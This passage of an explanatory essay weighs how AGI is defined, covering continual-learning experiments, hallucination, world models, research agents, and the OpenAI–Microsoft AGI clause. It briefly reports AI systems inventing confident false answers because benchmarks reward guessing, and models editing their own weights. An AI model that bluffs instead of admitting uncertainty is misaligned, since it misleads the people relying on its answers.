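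Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026) made that comparison in *Continual-ARC*, though with much smaller models. They gave each system 200 coloured-grid puzzles based on 25 rules, so each rule appeared eight times with different grids. Wrong answers and requests for worked examples added to a system's penalty. The researchers then froze each system and tested it on new puzzles, some with familiar rules and some with new ones. The table shows how much lower each system's penalty was than that of the same system starting from nothing.

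| System | Saving on familiar rules | Saving on new rules |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash, keeping notes | 12% | 0% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, keeping notes with expert guidance | 74% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, storing worked examples | 37% | −1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, storing a program for each rule | 65% | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, weights trained to imitate GLM | 57% | 29% |

All the figures of 12% or less are within the margin of error of zero. Stored material helped with rules the system had already seen, but only changing the weights clearly improved its performance on new ones. Qwen was imitating a stronger model, so it might have learned less from its own experience, but notes written by that model did not bring the same benefit. Frontier models may make better use of notes than these two, but the result suggests notes are a poor substitute for the way people get better at a whole type of work.

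### Changing the weights safely

In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues taught a small model 1,000 trivia facts and then asked it different general-knowledge questions. Ordinary training, which can adjust every weight, lowered its score on those questions by 89%. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of extra ones, still lowered it by 71%.

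Their own method reduced it to 11%. They replaced one layer of the network with a store of a million memory slots, only a few of which are active for any one word. For each new fact, the method finds the slots used heavily for that fact but rarely for ordinary text, then trains only the top 500. Most older knowledge survives because it is stored elsewhere. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) also found very little forgetting with this approach, while ordinary training badly damaged the model's mathematical reasoning. These results are encouraging, but learning a thousand facts in a small model is much less demanding than learning from years of experience in a frontier model.

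In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) let a model with 27 billion weights examine its failed answers to mathematics problems, run tests on itself and write new values directly into its weights. Its best edit raised its accuracy on 490 new problems by 6.6 percentage points. Smaller models from the same family either made no edit or damaged themselves.

This was closer to a repair than to learning. The original model often repeated itself until it ran out of space, in one case writing the same sentence 549 times. The edit made such failures rarer but added no new knowledge. Fan and colleagues emphasise that the model never got worse over eight sessions. But every session started again from the original weights, and five ended with no change, so the sessions provide no evidence that improvements build on one another.

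Google has tried to design networks that forget less. Its Titans design adds a small module that updates its own weights when it receives surprising input, while the main model stays frozen. A later approach, Nested Learning, updates different parts of the network at different speeds. A prototype called Hope did better than a standard model on several language and reasoning tests, but Goodhart says the results do not solve forgetting.

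### Does AGI need continual learning?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" that would take more than a few years to solve, and the OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever agreed. Amodei said there was some evidence that the problem was "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Judging by the published tests, Douglas's prediction was too optimistic, although a company could have a better, unpublished method.

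Others, including Amodei, are sceptical that AI needs continual learning. In February 2026 he also wondered whether leaving it out might make AI safer. According to Transformer, the researcher Nathan Lambert expects larger systems to become indistinguishable from people in this respect without any special method. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that LLMs could transform society without continual learning. That may well be true, but transforming society would not by itself make them AGI.

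Whether lasting memory counts as a missing ability depends on the definition of AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues require it, and GPT-5 scored 0% on it. Under a definition based on work, the lack of it matters only if it makes the work worse. For jobs that consist of similar tasks with good written records, notes may already be a good enough substitute. They are least convincing in jobs where people become experts through long practice, and the gap there is closing more slowly.

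### Invented facts

An LLM hallucinates when it presents something false as fact, such as a court case that never took place. It is trained to produce likely text, and a made-up citation can look exactly like a real one.

The way developers score models can make this worse. Suppose a model can reliably answer 60 out of 100 questions. If it guesses the other 40 and gets four right, it scores 64% and gives 36 wrong answers. If it answers "I don't know" to those 40, it scores 60% and gives no wrong answers. A benchmark that counts only correct answers will rank the guessing model higher, and developers who use that benchmark in training will reward guessing.

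No single figure can describe how often frontier models hallucinate, because the rate depends on how hard the questions are, whether the model can look things up, and whether it may decline to answer. GPT-5's score of zero for avoiding invented answers and the legal-research tools' hallucination rate of over 17% both come from older systems, so they don't show whether the newest models have improved.

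Retrieval makes the problem less serious because users can check the source, but the problem remains, as the legal tools showed. Checking also takes time, which makes the answer less useful. People misremember things too, so requiring an AGI never to invent anything would be too strict. A fairer requirement is that it can judge, about as well as a person can, when it is likely to be wrong. Burnell and colleagues include this self-monitoring in metacognition, one of the faculties for which they found few good tests.

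### Models of the physical world

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, does not think LLMs are a viable path to human-level intelligence. He thinks an intelligent system needs a world model, which lets it predict how a situation will develop and what its own actions would change. For example, a person can predict, without trying it, that a glass pushed off the edge of a table will fall.

The Indian Express article *Why AI systems don’t learn on their own* summarises a March 2026 paper by LeCun, Emmanuel Dupoux and Jitendra Malik that distinguishes learning by observation from learning by action. Observation, which includes text prediction, works well with huge amounts of data, but a system that only observes cannot tell causes from correlations. Trial and error reveals what actions cause, but requires very many attempts. At present, engineers decide what a model learns, and the learning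 ends before release. Toddlers switch on their own between watching and trying, and the paper proposes a controller that would let machines do the same.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google disagrees about how much a machine can do by learning language. He told Musser that language may be an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that learning it could enable a machine to do many others. In people, language is separate from some other abilities, since someone who loses the power of speech after a brain injury may still be able to play chess or compose music. But he says that LLMs don't separate language and reasoning so cleanly, and that they can use other programs for tasks they do poorly.

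Tests that use words alone can't settle whether a model can predict how physical objects behave. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 full marks for common sense, and their questions include what happens when a glass bottle falls on concrete. But people have written a lot about broken glass, so a model could learn the answer without being able to predict much about an unfamiliar object.

Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 is better evidence against LeCun, because Astra had to discover how each game worked by acting in it, but the games are much simpler than a kitchen. In *Continual Learning Bench*, older frontier models had to learn from a series of disease studies that contained misleading correlations. None found the underlying pattern, and the correlations appeared to mislead them, which is the weakness LeCun and his co-authors describe.

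Much of the dispute depends on what counts as an LLM. LeCun may well be right about systems that have learned only by predicting text, but developers now train frontier models by trial and error as well. If the term includes systems like Astra, his claim looks weaker than it did a year ago. Current systems still cannot direct their own learning after release, which is again a problem of continual learning.

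Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to "devour the entire Internet" and should learn better than people do while reading less. This criticism is serious under Chollet's definition, which is about efficient learning, but it matters much less if AGI only has to match what people can do.

### Robots and the need for a body

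Learning by trial and error is especially hard for robots. A program can play a game millions of times, but a robot learning to carry plates has to practise in real time and will break some. Simulations help if they resemble the real world closely enough. The internet also has far more text than recordings of how a hand should move and how hard it should grip.

Douglas predicted that robotics would "start working" much faster than people expected, which implies that it did not yet work very well. The AI improvements described so far are weak evidence that this has changed, because the tests all take place on computers.

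Hendrycks and colleagues leave out movement and touch because they want to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors and motors. This seems right for a definition based on thinking, since a person who becomes completely paralysed does not lose their general intelligence. But that person probably learned a great deal about the world by moving around in it, so the example does not show that a mind could develop equally well without a body. LeCun's argument is mainly about this earlier learning.

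Burnell and colleagues leave slightly more room for physical skill, since they list motor movements among the outputs a system might produce. Physical skill matters most for definitions based on work, such as HLMI and the one in OpenAI's Charter. An AI system without a body could tell a person what to do, and a business might be happy with that, but the system would not have taken over a plumber's job if a person still had to fix the pipe.

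### Original ideas

Goertzel told Musser that Astra does only what he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. That is one user's impression, and creativity is hard to test more rigorously. Burnell and colleagues note that people usually expect a creative idea to be both new and good, but that judging whether a new idea is good can be very subjective. They would instead test related abilities, such as switching between ways of thinking.

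Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave them to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. One paper was about the personas that LLMs adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model receives data unlike its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models, and additional credits for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the resulting papers as conference reviewers would, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

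The agents did all the engineering themselves. They ran hundreds of experiments, fixed faulty machines and proposed hypotheses similar to the human authors' early ideas. But they abandoned the hypotheses after small, unconvincing tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both finished with more than half of their budget for AI models unspent.

Criticism didn't help the agents much. They could send drafts to an AI reviewer, which didn't recommend acceptance in any of the fifteen rounds and raised many of the problems that the human experts later found. The agents needed to start again with a better design, but they mainly added caveats and narrowed their claims. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented their data. The agents failed more through poor judgment. For example, one agent tried a few signals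 without success and concluded that no useful signal existed.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Lack of time doesn't explain why the agents stopped exploring so early, although they had only six days and the original authors had worked for months. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness, they saw nearly all the same problems. They planned to test stronger models next, so we can't draw definite conclusions about Astra or Opus 5 from this study.

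AI systems have been much more successful with open problems in mathematics, possibly because a proof is easier to check than a decision about which experiment is worth running. In fields where work is harder to check, a person can choose the direction and judge the results while agents do the engineering. The weakness then matters less for productivity, but the person still has to do the part of the job that agents do worst. The researchers in this study also supplied the research questions, so nobody tested whether the agents could think of good ones.

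Whether AGI requires any of this depends on which people it has to match. Most adults could not write a paper good enough for NeurIPS, so it would be odd to demand one from a system that only has to equal a typical person. Goertzel's complaint has a similar problem, since a system that could do everything he can would be well above the human average. But most people have to decide when an approach isn't working and try something else, whether planning an experiment or looking for a leak. Both agents did that badly.

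## Why is there no agreed definition?

Defining AGI involves other choices besides whether it has to match a typical adult or a good researcher. The table shows the main choices, with examples of how people have made them.

| Choice | Options | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Which people? | The median adult, a well-educated adult, an expert, or all experts together | Burnell and colleagues use a representative sample of adults, and Hendrycks and colleagues a well-educated adult |
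| Which work? | Thinking only, or physical work too | Morris and colleagues leave out physical tasks, while HLMI seems to include them |
| Skill or learning? | Able to do the tasks already, or able to learn them | The Charter is about doing work, and Chollet's definition is about learning efficiently |
| Results or process? | What the system achieves, or how it does so | Morris and colleagues look only at results, while Hendrycks and colleagues object to workarounds |
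| Peak or reliable performance? | Its best attempt, or nearly every attempt | METR's time horizons are much shorter at 80% success than at 50% |
| Model alone or with tools? | The bare model, or everything the user gets | Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another |
| Does consciousness matter? | Yes or no | Gubrud did not require it, but some people who say "AGI" now do |

The first row has four options and the other six have two each, so there are 4 × 2⁶ = 256 possible definitions. Most have no defenders, but two people who agree that AGI means "human-level AI" can still have very different machines in mind.

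A short definition can leave several of these choices unstated. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, has described AGI as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do" (quoted in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). The tasks include planning a holiday and following an argument if "humans" means typical people, but also composing like Beethoven and proving new theorems if it means anyone at all. Under the second reading, no individual person has ever had general intelligence.

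People differ in education, culture and access to tools, so "human-level" is indefinite when whoever uses it doesn't specify these things. Majumdar goes too far in concluding that the phrase has no definite reference point, because a human baseline can specify them, as Burnell and colleagues' does.

Judging a system by its peak performance rather than its reliable performance can reverse the result. Suppose a system solves a certain problem on half its attempts, and each attempt is independent. It has a 99.9% chance of solving the problem at least once in ten tries, but only a 0.1% chance of solving it all ten times. Such a system might be very useful to a mathematician who can check the answers, but it is too unreliable for an airline to use.

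Goldfeder and colleagues leave consciousness out of their classification of definitions because they know of no test for it that could guide engineers. Someone who thinks real intelligence requires inner experience could therefore accept all of a machine's test results and still deny that it is an AGI.

### Is human intelligence general?

LeCun thinks general intelligence should not be defined as human-level intelligence, because human intelligence is itself highly specialised. In December 2025 he called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS" on a podcast, according to The Decoder. Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect".

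LeCun made the argument more fully in a paper with Goldfeder and others. Evolution made people good at what their survival depended on, such as walking and making sense of what they see. People find these things easy and chess hard, although chess is much easier to program. Roboticists call this Moravec's paradox. Goldfeder and colleagues think people mistake their own specialities for general ability. Even Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best chess player of all time, is good only by human standards, since computers beat him easily. People also can't do some things other animals do well, such as finding their way by echoes.

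The chess example is a poor one because losing to a computer shows a limit on skill, and generality is about breadth. The program that beats Carlsen may be unable to do anything else. Echolocation is a better example of a limit on human generality, although some blind people have learned a crude form of it by clicking their tongues. Hassabis's defenders would point to that kind of adaptability.

Hassabis responds that LeCun has confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, Legg and Hutter's term for doing well across all the environments a computer could simulate. He makes the weaker claim that the brain is like a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that can carry out any computation. He thinks a brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Elon Musk has sided with Hassabis.

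Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. This is true, but the same limit applies to every physical machine. For example, a rule that gives a yes-or-no answer based on 100 yes-or-no facts must assign an answer to each of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations of facts. Writing down a typical rule of this kind would take about 10³⁰ bits, far more than all the world's computers can store. Almost all of these rules have no pattern, so no person or machine could learn them, and nobody would have a reason to try.

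They also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It implies that no problem-solving method beats any other on average across all possible problems. But that average gives patternless problems the same weight as useful ones. The problems people face usually have patterns, so one method can be better than another at a very wide range of them.

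The two sides seem to agree that people can learn a great many things and that nothing with finite resources could learn everything. They disagree mainly about whether to call people's ability to learn "general". Both men said at Davos in January 2026 that LLMs are not a path to human-level intelligence, according to Fortune (2026), so the dispute does not reflect different opinions of chatbots.

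The choice of term affects what researchers aim for, since a goal modelled on people leaves out useful things that people can't do. At Meta, LeCun preferred "advanced machine intelligence", or AMI, according to Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. He now proposes "superhuman adaptable intelligence" with Goldfeder and colleagues, meaning a system that could learn to outdo people at anything important they do, and could also do things they can't.

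This proposal has some of the same problems as the definitions it is meant to replace. Goldfeder and colleagues require a definition to be feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and they object to the Charter's definition partly because testers would need an ever-growing set of tasks. Testing for "anything important" would require much the same, and testers would first have to agree on what is important. Goldfeder and colleagues suggest measuring how fast a system learns, but testers would still have to choose which tasks to use.

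### Why better AI may not end the argument

In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie described what he called "essentially contested concepts", such as democracy and art. People who fully understand such a concept still disagree about where it applies, because the word expresses approval as well as describing something. Two observers might agree on every fact about a country's elections but disagree on whether it is a democracy, because they have different views of what makes a political system good.

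J. E. Aguilera Briones applies this idea to AGI in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a June 2026 paper. "Intelligence" has several of the features Gallie listed. Calling something intelligent praises it, the concept has many parts, people revise it when new cases appear, and rivals know they use it differently. Gallie also thought that rivals must recognise some shared example, and Aguilera Briones leaves open whether they do in this case. Humans are the obvious candidate, but LeCun's dispute with Hassabis suggests that not all researchers accept them as an example of general intelligence.

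If the idea fits even partly, more evidence about what AI systems can do will not be enough to produce agreement. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell was more hopeful in a 2024 essay in *Science*. She expected the meaning of AGI to emerge from long-term research rather than from media debates or lawsuits. Research can't show whether memory should count for more than mathematics, but it could make the question unimportant by producing a system that meets every serious definition. That would leave little to argue about except consciousness.

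Disagreement over the definition is hard to avoid because current AI systems have uneven abilities. A person who reasons well can normally also remember last week, learn a new job and work without constant supervision, so it hardly matters which of these abilities "general intelligence" refers to. AI systems have some of these abilities without the others, so whether they count as generally intelligent depends on which abilities the definition requires.

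### How to judge a definition

Aguilera Briones does not look for the one true definition, but asks which definitions could settle a public claim that a system is an AGI. The paper rates them on five criteria:

- **Testable:** competent judges would agree on whether a system had passed.
- **Broad:** the definition requires a wide range of abilities, and nobody can quietly change the range after seeing the results.
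- **Clear on autonomy:** it states whether the system must set its own goals.
- **Clear comparison:** it states exactly whom or what the system must match.
- **Stable:** the threshold keeps the same meaning over time.

| Type of definition | Testable | Broad | Clear on autonomy | Clear comparison | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beats people at tasks the claimant chooses | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
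| Does paid work (the Charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Reaches a level (Morris and colleagues) | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Matches the human range of abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Learns efficiently (Chollet) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

The paper gives no totals because a single number would hide the differences. A separate audit covers who wrote the definition, who gains if a system meets it, who certifies the result, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who may change the rules. A definition can be technically good and still be a poor public standard if the company that profits when a system meets it also certifies the result.

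Some of the ratings are debatable. The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues gets a high mark for testability, although its scores depend on the graders' judgement. Aguilera Briones chose and rated all the definitions alone, and acknowledges that other people need to repeat the exercise.

The paper is most useful for its analysis of a common argument, that the AI systems of 2023 to 2025 were already AGIs because they outperformed a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. This conclusion follows only if the definition lets the person making the claim choose the tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues also use a well-educated adult as the comparison, but they require a system to match that adult across the whole range of abilities. The argument therefore uses the same comparison as their stricter definition, but applies the lower standard of a looser one.

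Part of this analysis is out of date. Aguilera Briones says the learning-efficiency definition does not support the claim either, because AI systems did badly on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025. By OpenAI's figures, Astra can now solve nearly all of those puzzles, so the puzzles no longer show that the newest models fall short.

The ratings also depend on what the definition is for. Aguilera Briones points out that a definition meant to give early warning of danger should tolerate false alarms, which would be unacceptable in one used to decide whether a contract has been met. Forecasters need a definition tied to trends they can measure. Even people with nothing to gain can therefore have good reasons to define AGI differently.

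### Promises and contracts that depend on AGI

Some people have something to gain from how AGI is defined, because important commitments have depended on the word. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. It promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

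To keep this promise, OpenAI would have to decide what counts as AGI, estimate how soon a rival will build it, and approve of the rival's values. Each of these judgements gives it a way to conclude that the promise does not yet apply. For example, if a rival were likely to build an AI system within two years that did all office work better than people, OpenAI could still argue that the system would not meet the Charter's definition because too much valuable work is physical.

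In April, Altman (2026) published a new statement of OpenAI's principles, *Our principles*, that did not repeat the promise, as Euronews (2026) pointed out. He does expect periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. That is a much weaker commitment, since companies can collaborate on safety while still competing. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, so it is unclear whether the company considers the old promise binding. OpenAI's vision of AGI was also central to Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, according to The Indian Express' *What does AGI mean for OpenAI now?*.

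Microsoft had a more direct financial interest in the definition. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to license only some of its "pre-AGI technologies". For years, under the companies' agreement, Microsoft would have lost its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI had achieved AGI (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*).

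The Charter's definition was too vague for a contract like this. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that the companies had agreed on a financial test in 2023. According to a summary of the report quoted by Willison, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total.

The reported $100 billion profit threshold has little to do with intelligence. If several companies built equally good AGIs, competition might keep prices so low that none of them reached it, while a narrow system for choosing advertisements could conceivably make that much. Profits are easier to measure than cognitive abilities, but the test required only the ability to generate them, so the companies using it could still have argued about forecasts.

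In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any claim by the company to have reached AGI. This addressed a conflict of interest, because declaring AGI would end OpenAI's payments to Microsoft and Microsoft's exclusive rights. OpenAI therefore had a reason to declare it early, and Microsoft had a reason to object. OpenAI did not say in the announcement what definition of AGI the panel would use.

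The companies changed the terms again on 27 April 2026, as the table shows. Azure is Microsoft's cloud computing service.

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI, but exclusive only until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue until the panel verifies AGI | A share of revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total |
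| Microsoft's rights to research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
| Where OpenAI can sell its products | With some exceptions, access for developers only through Azure until AGI | Through any cloud provider |

OpenAI (2026), announcing the new terms, describes its payments as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and does not mention AGI. Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026), which analyses Microsoft's business, both infer from this phrase that the AGI clause is no longer in force. They are probably right, although the announcement only summarises the contract. OpenAI and Microsoft had strong reasons to define AGI precisely, but they seem to have found it easier to agree on dates and a cap.

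### New names for the goal

Some developers have begun to talk about other goals. Das (2025), in *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI*, reported that Meta had appointed Alexandr Wang to lead its Superintelligence Labs and that Microsoft had started a superintelligence team under Mustafa Suleyman. Suleyman calls his team's aim "humanist superintelligence", meaning advanced AI that serves people, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in 2024 that he preferred the term "powerful AI" because he found "AGI" imprecise and thought it had too many associations with science fiction.

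OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) used "superintelligence" for systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". A company that adopts the term may be aiming for such systems, or it may want to avoid arguing about whether it has already built an AGI. OpenAI uses both terms, and in June 2026 its public policy agenda still described its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits everyone.

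Using a different term still leaves the choices in the first table to be made. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". To enforce such a limit, someone would have to decide which people to compare superintelligence with, on which tasks, and whether those people may use AI themselves.

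### Should researchers give up the term?

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that the term does more harm than good as a goal for the field. Because everyone uses the same word, people assume that they agree on what to build and never discuss it properly. The vagueness also makes bad science easier, because any impressive result can be counted as progress towards AGI if nobody has said what would count against that claim.

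Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also argue that definitions that look technical can contain judgments about what society should value, such as the emphasis on economically valuable work in OpenAI's Charter. Money and luck can then make a goal popular regardless of its merit. For decades, the field neglected the neural networks behind today's AI while industry invested heavily in expert systems. The researchers worry that the pursuit of AGI could narrow research again.

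They also complain of what they call "generality debt". A developer who promises a system that can do anything can put off deciding what it is for, how to test it and who might suffer if it fails. Like a financial debt, these decisions become harder to deal with the longer the developer postpones them.

"Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research" calls for researchers to pursue several specific goals and to involve more disciplines and communities in choosing them. Specific goals would be easier to test. If the field needs a single goal, the paper suggests "supporting and benefiting human beings". That would be a good reason to do research, but it is even harder to define than AGI and would not tell researchers what to build.

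Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, raised a different objection in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025). They argued that no level of capability will bring sudden economic effects, because businesses are slow to adopt new technology. On this view, even a perfect definition would not identify a date that matters much to companies or governments. Their argument is persuasive about ordinary economic change, but less so about dangers that do not depend on wide adoption, such as one group using a very capable system for cyberattacks.

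The best reason to keep the term is the one its inventors had, which was to distinguish systems with broad abilities from specialised programs. If a list of specific goals replaced it, researchers might go back to building only specialised programs, one for each goal, and nobody would be working on a system that can learn something not on the list. The success of LLMs supports this argument, since developers got translation, programming and legal research from one kind of system without pursuing each separately.

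Disagreement alone is also a weak reason to abandon a word. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that "privacy" and "fairness" are contested too, and they cite an argument that the disagreement helps "privacy" adapt to new technology. They object to people using "AGI" as if its meaning were settled. Researchers could fix this by stating their definition each time they use the term.

That remedy works less well when something has to happen on the day AGI arrives. Medical researchers can work towards better health without agreeing on exactly what health is, but nobody would write a contract that ends when the population becomes healthy.

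## Has AGI already been reached?

Researchers have claimed since at least 2023 that AGI has arrived or begun to arrive. That March, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", which described GPT-4 as an early and incomplete version of an AGI. According to Krakauer, they showed that the model could solve novel tasks in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. Critics responded with Chollet's point that training can produce skill without general ability. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, the two sides largely agreed about what GPT-4 had done, but not about whether it counted as general intelligence.

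Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig went further in an essay the same year, arguing that AGI was already here, since LLMs could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. "We got AGI when we started to have language," Agüera y Arcas told Musser.

Others looked to the Turing test, proposed by the mathematician Alan Turing in 1950, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego ran a version of it in 2025. Each judge chatted for five minutes with a person and an AI system, then decided which was the person. Judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73% of the time, as Erika Johnson recounts in an article for the university. Guessing would have given 50%. However, the researchers had instructed GPT-4.5 to play a particular character, and judges mistook even ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s,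 for the person 23% of the time. Turing had also imagined judges who would ask for sonnets, sums and chess moves, which is a much harder test than five minutes of small talk.

### Chen and colleagues: people aren't perfect either

The most careful argument for yes appeared in *Nature* in February 2026, under the title *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks wrote it, also at San Diego. (Leon Bergen is not the Bergen of the Turing test study.) Their argument runs roughly as follows:

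1. General intelligence means having enough breadth and depth of cognitive ability. Breadth means ability in many domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning. Depth means doing well in them and not just superficially.
2. Individual people are the clearest examples of general intelligence, so they show how much is enough.
3. No individual person is perfect or can do every cognitive task, so an AGI does not have to be perfect or universal.
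4. An AGI does not have to work as a human brain does, or to surpass people.
5. Frontier LLMs show as much breadth and depth as we would accept as evidence of general intelligence in a person.
6. Therefore current LLMs have general intelligence.

For the fifth premise, Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The first requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second requires gold medals at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They think LLMs have reached the first two tiers, and that the third can't be necessary for general intelligence because so few people reach it.

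They answer several objections by comparing LLMs with people. LLMs invent facts, but people also have false memories. LLMs have no body, but the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it.

The third premise is clearly true, and it answers the objection that a system isn't an AGI because it sometimes makes mistakes. But it doesn't establish which abilities an AGI can lack. Nobody can do everything, but nearly everybody can do some things, such as remember tomorrow what a colleague explained today. A system that can't do this differs from people in a way that someone who never learned physics doesn't.

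Chen and colleagues could reply that people with severe amnesia can't do it either. But those people, like Hawking, lack one ability and have nearly all the others, whereas LLMs may lack several at once. No human example shows how many of these abilities a mind can lack and still be general.

The fifth premise also infers broad ability from a few results, which is safer for people than for machines because human abilities tend to be correlated. The article's initial definition is stricter than its tiers. A commenter in Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) quotes it as a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", and an olympiad medal and a PhD-level answer are a small sample of those tasks. *Turing cycles* (2026) raises a further objection, that the argument treats "general intelligence" in the ordinary sense as the same thing as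 AGI.

### Is behaviour the right standard?

Several critics reject the standard itself because Chen and colleagues judge intelligence by what a system does. One commenter on Leiter Reports raises the old objection that a table listing a good reply to every possible conversation would pass any typed test, yet nobody would call it intelligent. This shows that the right behaviour does not logically guarantee intelligence, but no such table could exist. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10⁴⁰⁰ possible sequences of 100 words, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Any system that replies well must therefore work out its replies in a way that needs far less storage.

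In *AI and the human mind*, a reply published in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that the comparison with people is lopsided. Nobody fully understands how the mind produces behaviour, so we have no alternative to calling people intelligent. We do have an alternative for LLMs, because engineers built them and know that they work by statistically predicting text. He would accept a machine as an AGI only if this mechanism could not fully explain its behaviour.

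That condition seems impossible to meet, since some mechanism must account for whatever any machine does. It would also imply, oddly, that people would stop being intelligent if neuroscientists finished explaining the brain. Vannacci also overstates how much prediction explains. It describes what developers trained the model to do, but not how the model gets from a question to a correct proof. Leon Bergen says that researchers "do not understand why we were successful".

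Salvaggio (2026) makes a more persuasive argument in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, which is that judging LLMs by how intelligent they look is circular. Engineers design LLMs to produce language that looks intelligent, so looking intelligent can't be the test. This argument works well against the Turing test but less well for tasks where fluent language can't fool anyone. Salvaggio accepts this for programming, since code either runs or doesn't.

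*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Gary Marcus, offers the best evidence that similar answers can come from different processes. The paper, a longer version of the three critics' response in *Nature*, describes an experiment in which people and LLMs rated how reliable news sources were. Their final ratings often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people often became less confident or declined to judge, while the models tended to give a confident verdict even if the uncertainty was flagged in the material itself. Because the researchers found this weakness by observing what the models did, it is a reason to test behaviour more thoroughly rather than to stop relying on it.

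Quattrociocchi and colleagues also accuse Chen's team of changing the meaning of AGI, which they say originally required flexible competence in new situations. They treat economic definitions as a later distortion. Gubrud's 1997 use of the term complicates that history, because it was already about taking over human work.

They also object to the evidence. They repeat the common complaint that developers train models for the benchmarks, and they cite medical models that kept answering correctly after researchers removed key information, which suggests the models had never relied on it. Small changes to the questions also made these models unreliable. Some of their other evidence is now old, such as 2023 studies of which tasks AI could do at work.

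### What Brockman, Huang and OpenAI claimed

The argument became much more public when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At a press briefing before the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He expected that people would later date AGI's creation to about this time, and added that "it might be about this model". When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026), which quotes The New Stack's report of the exchange, concludes that AGI is now a marketing term that OpenAI can use freely.

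Brockman was more direct in an interview with the newsletter Stratechery: "For me personally, I do think we're there."

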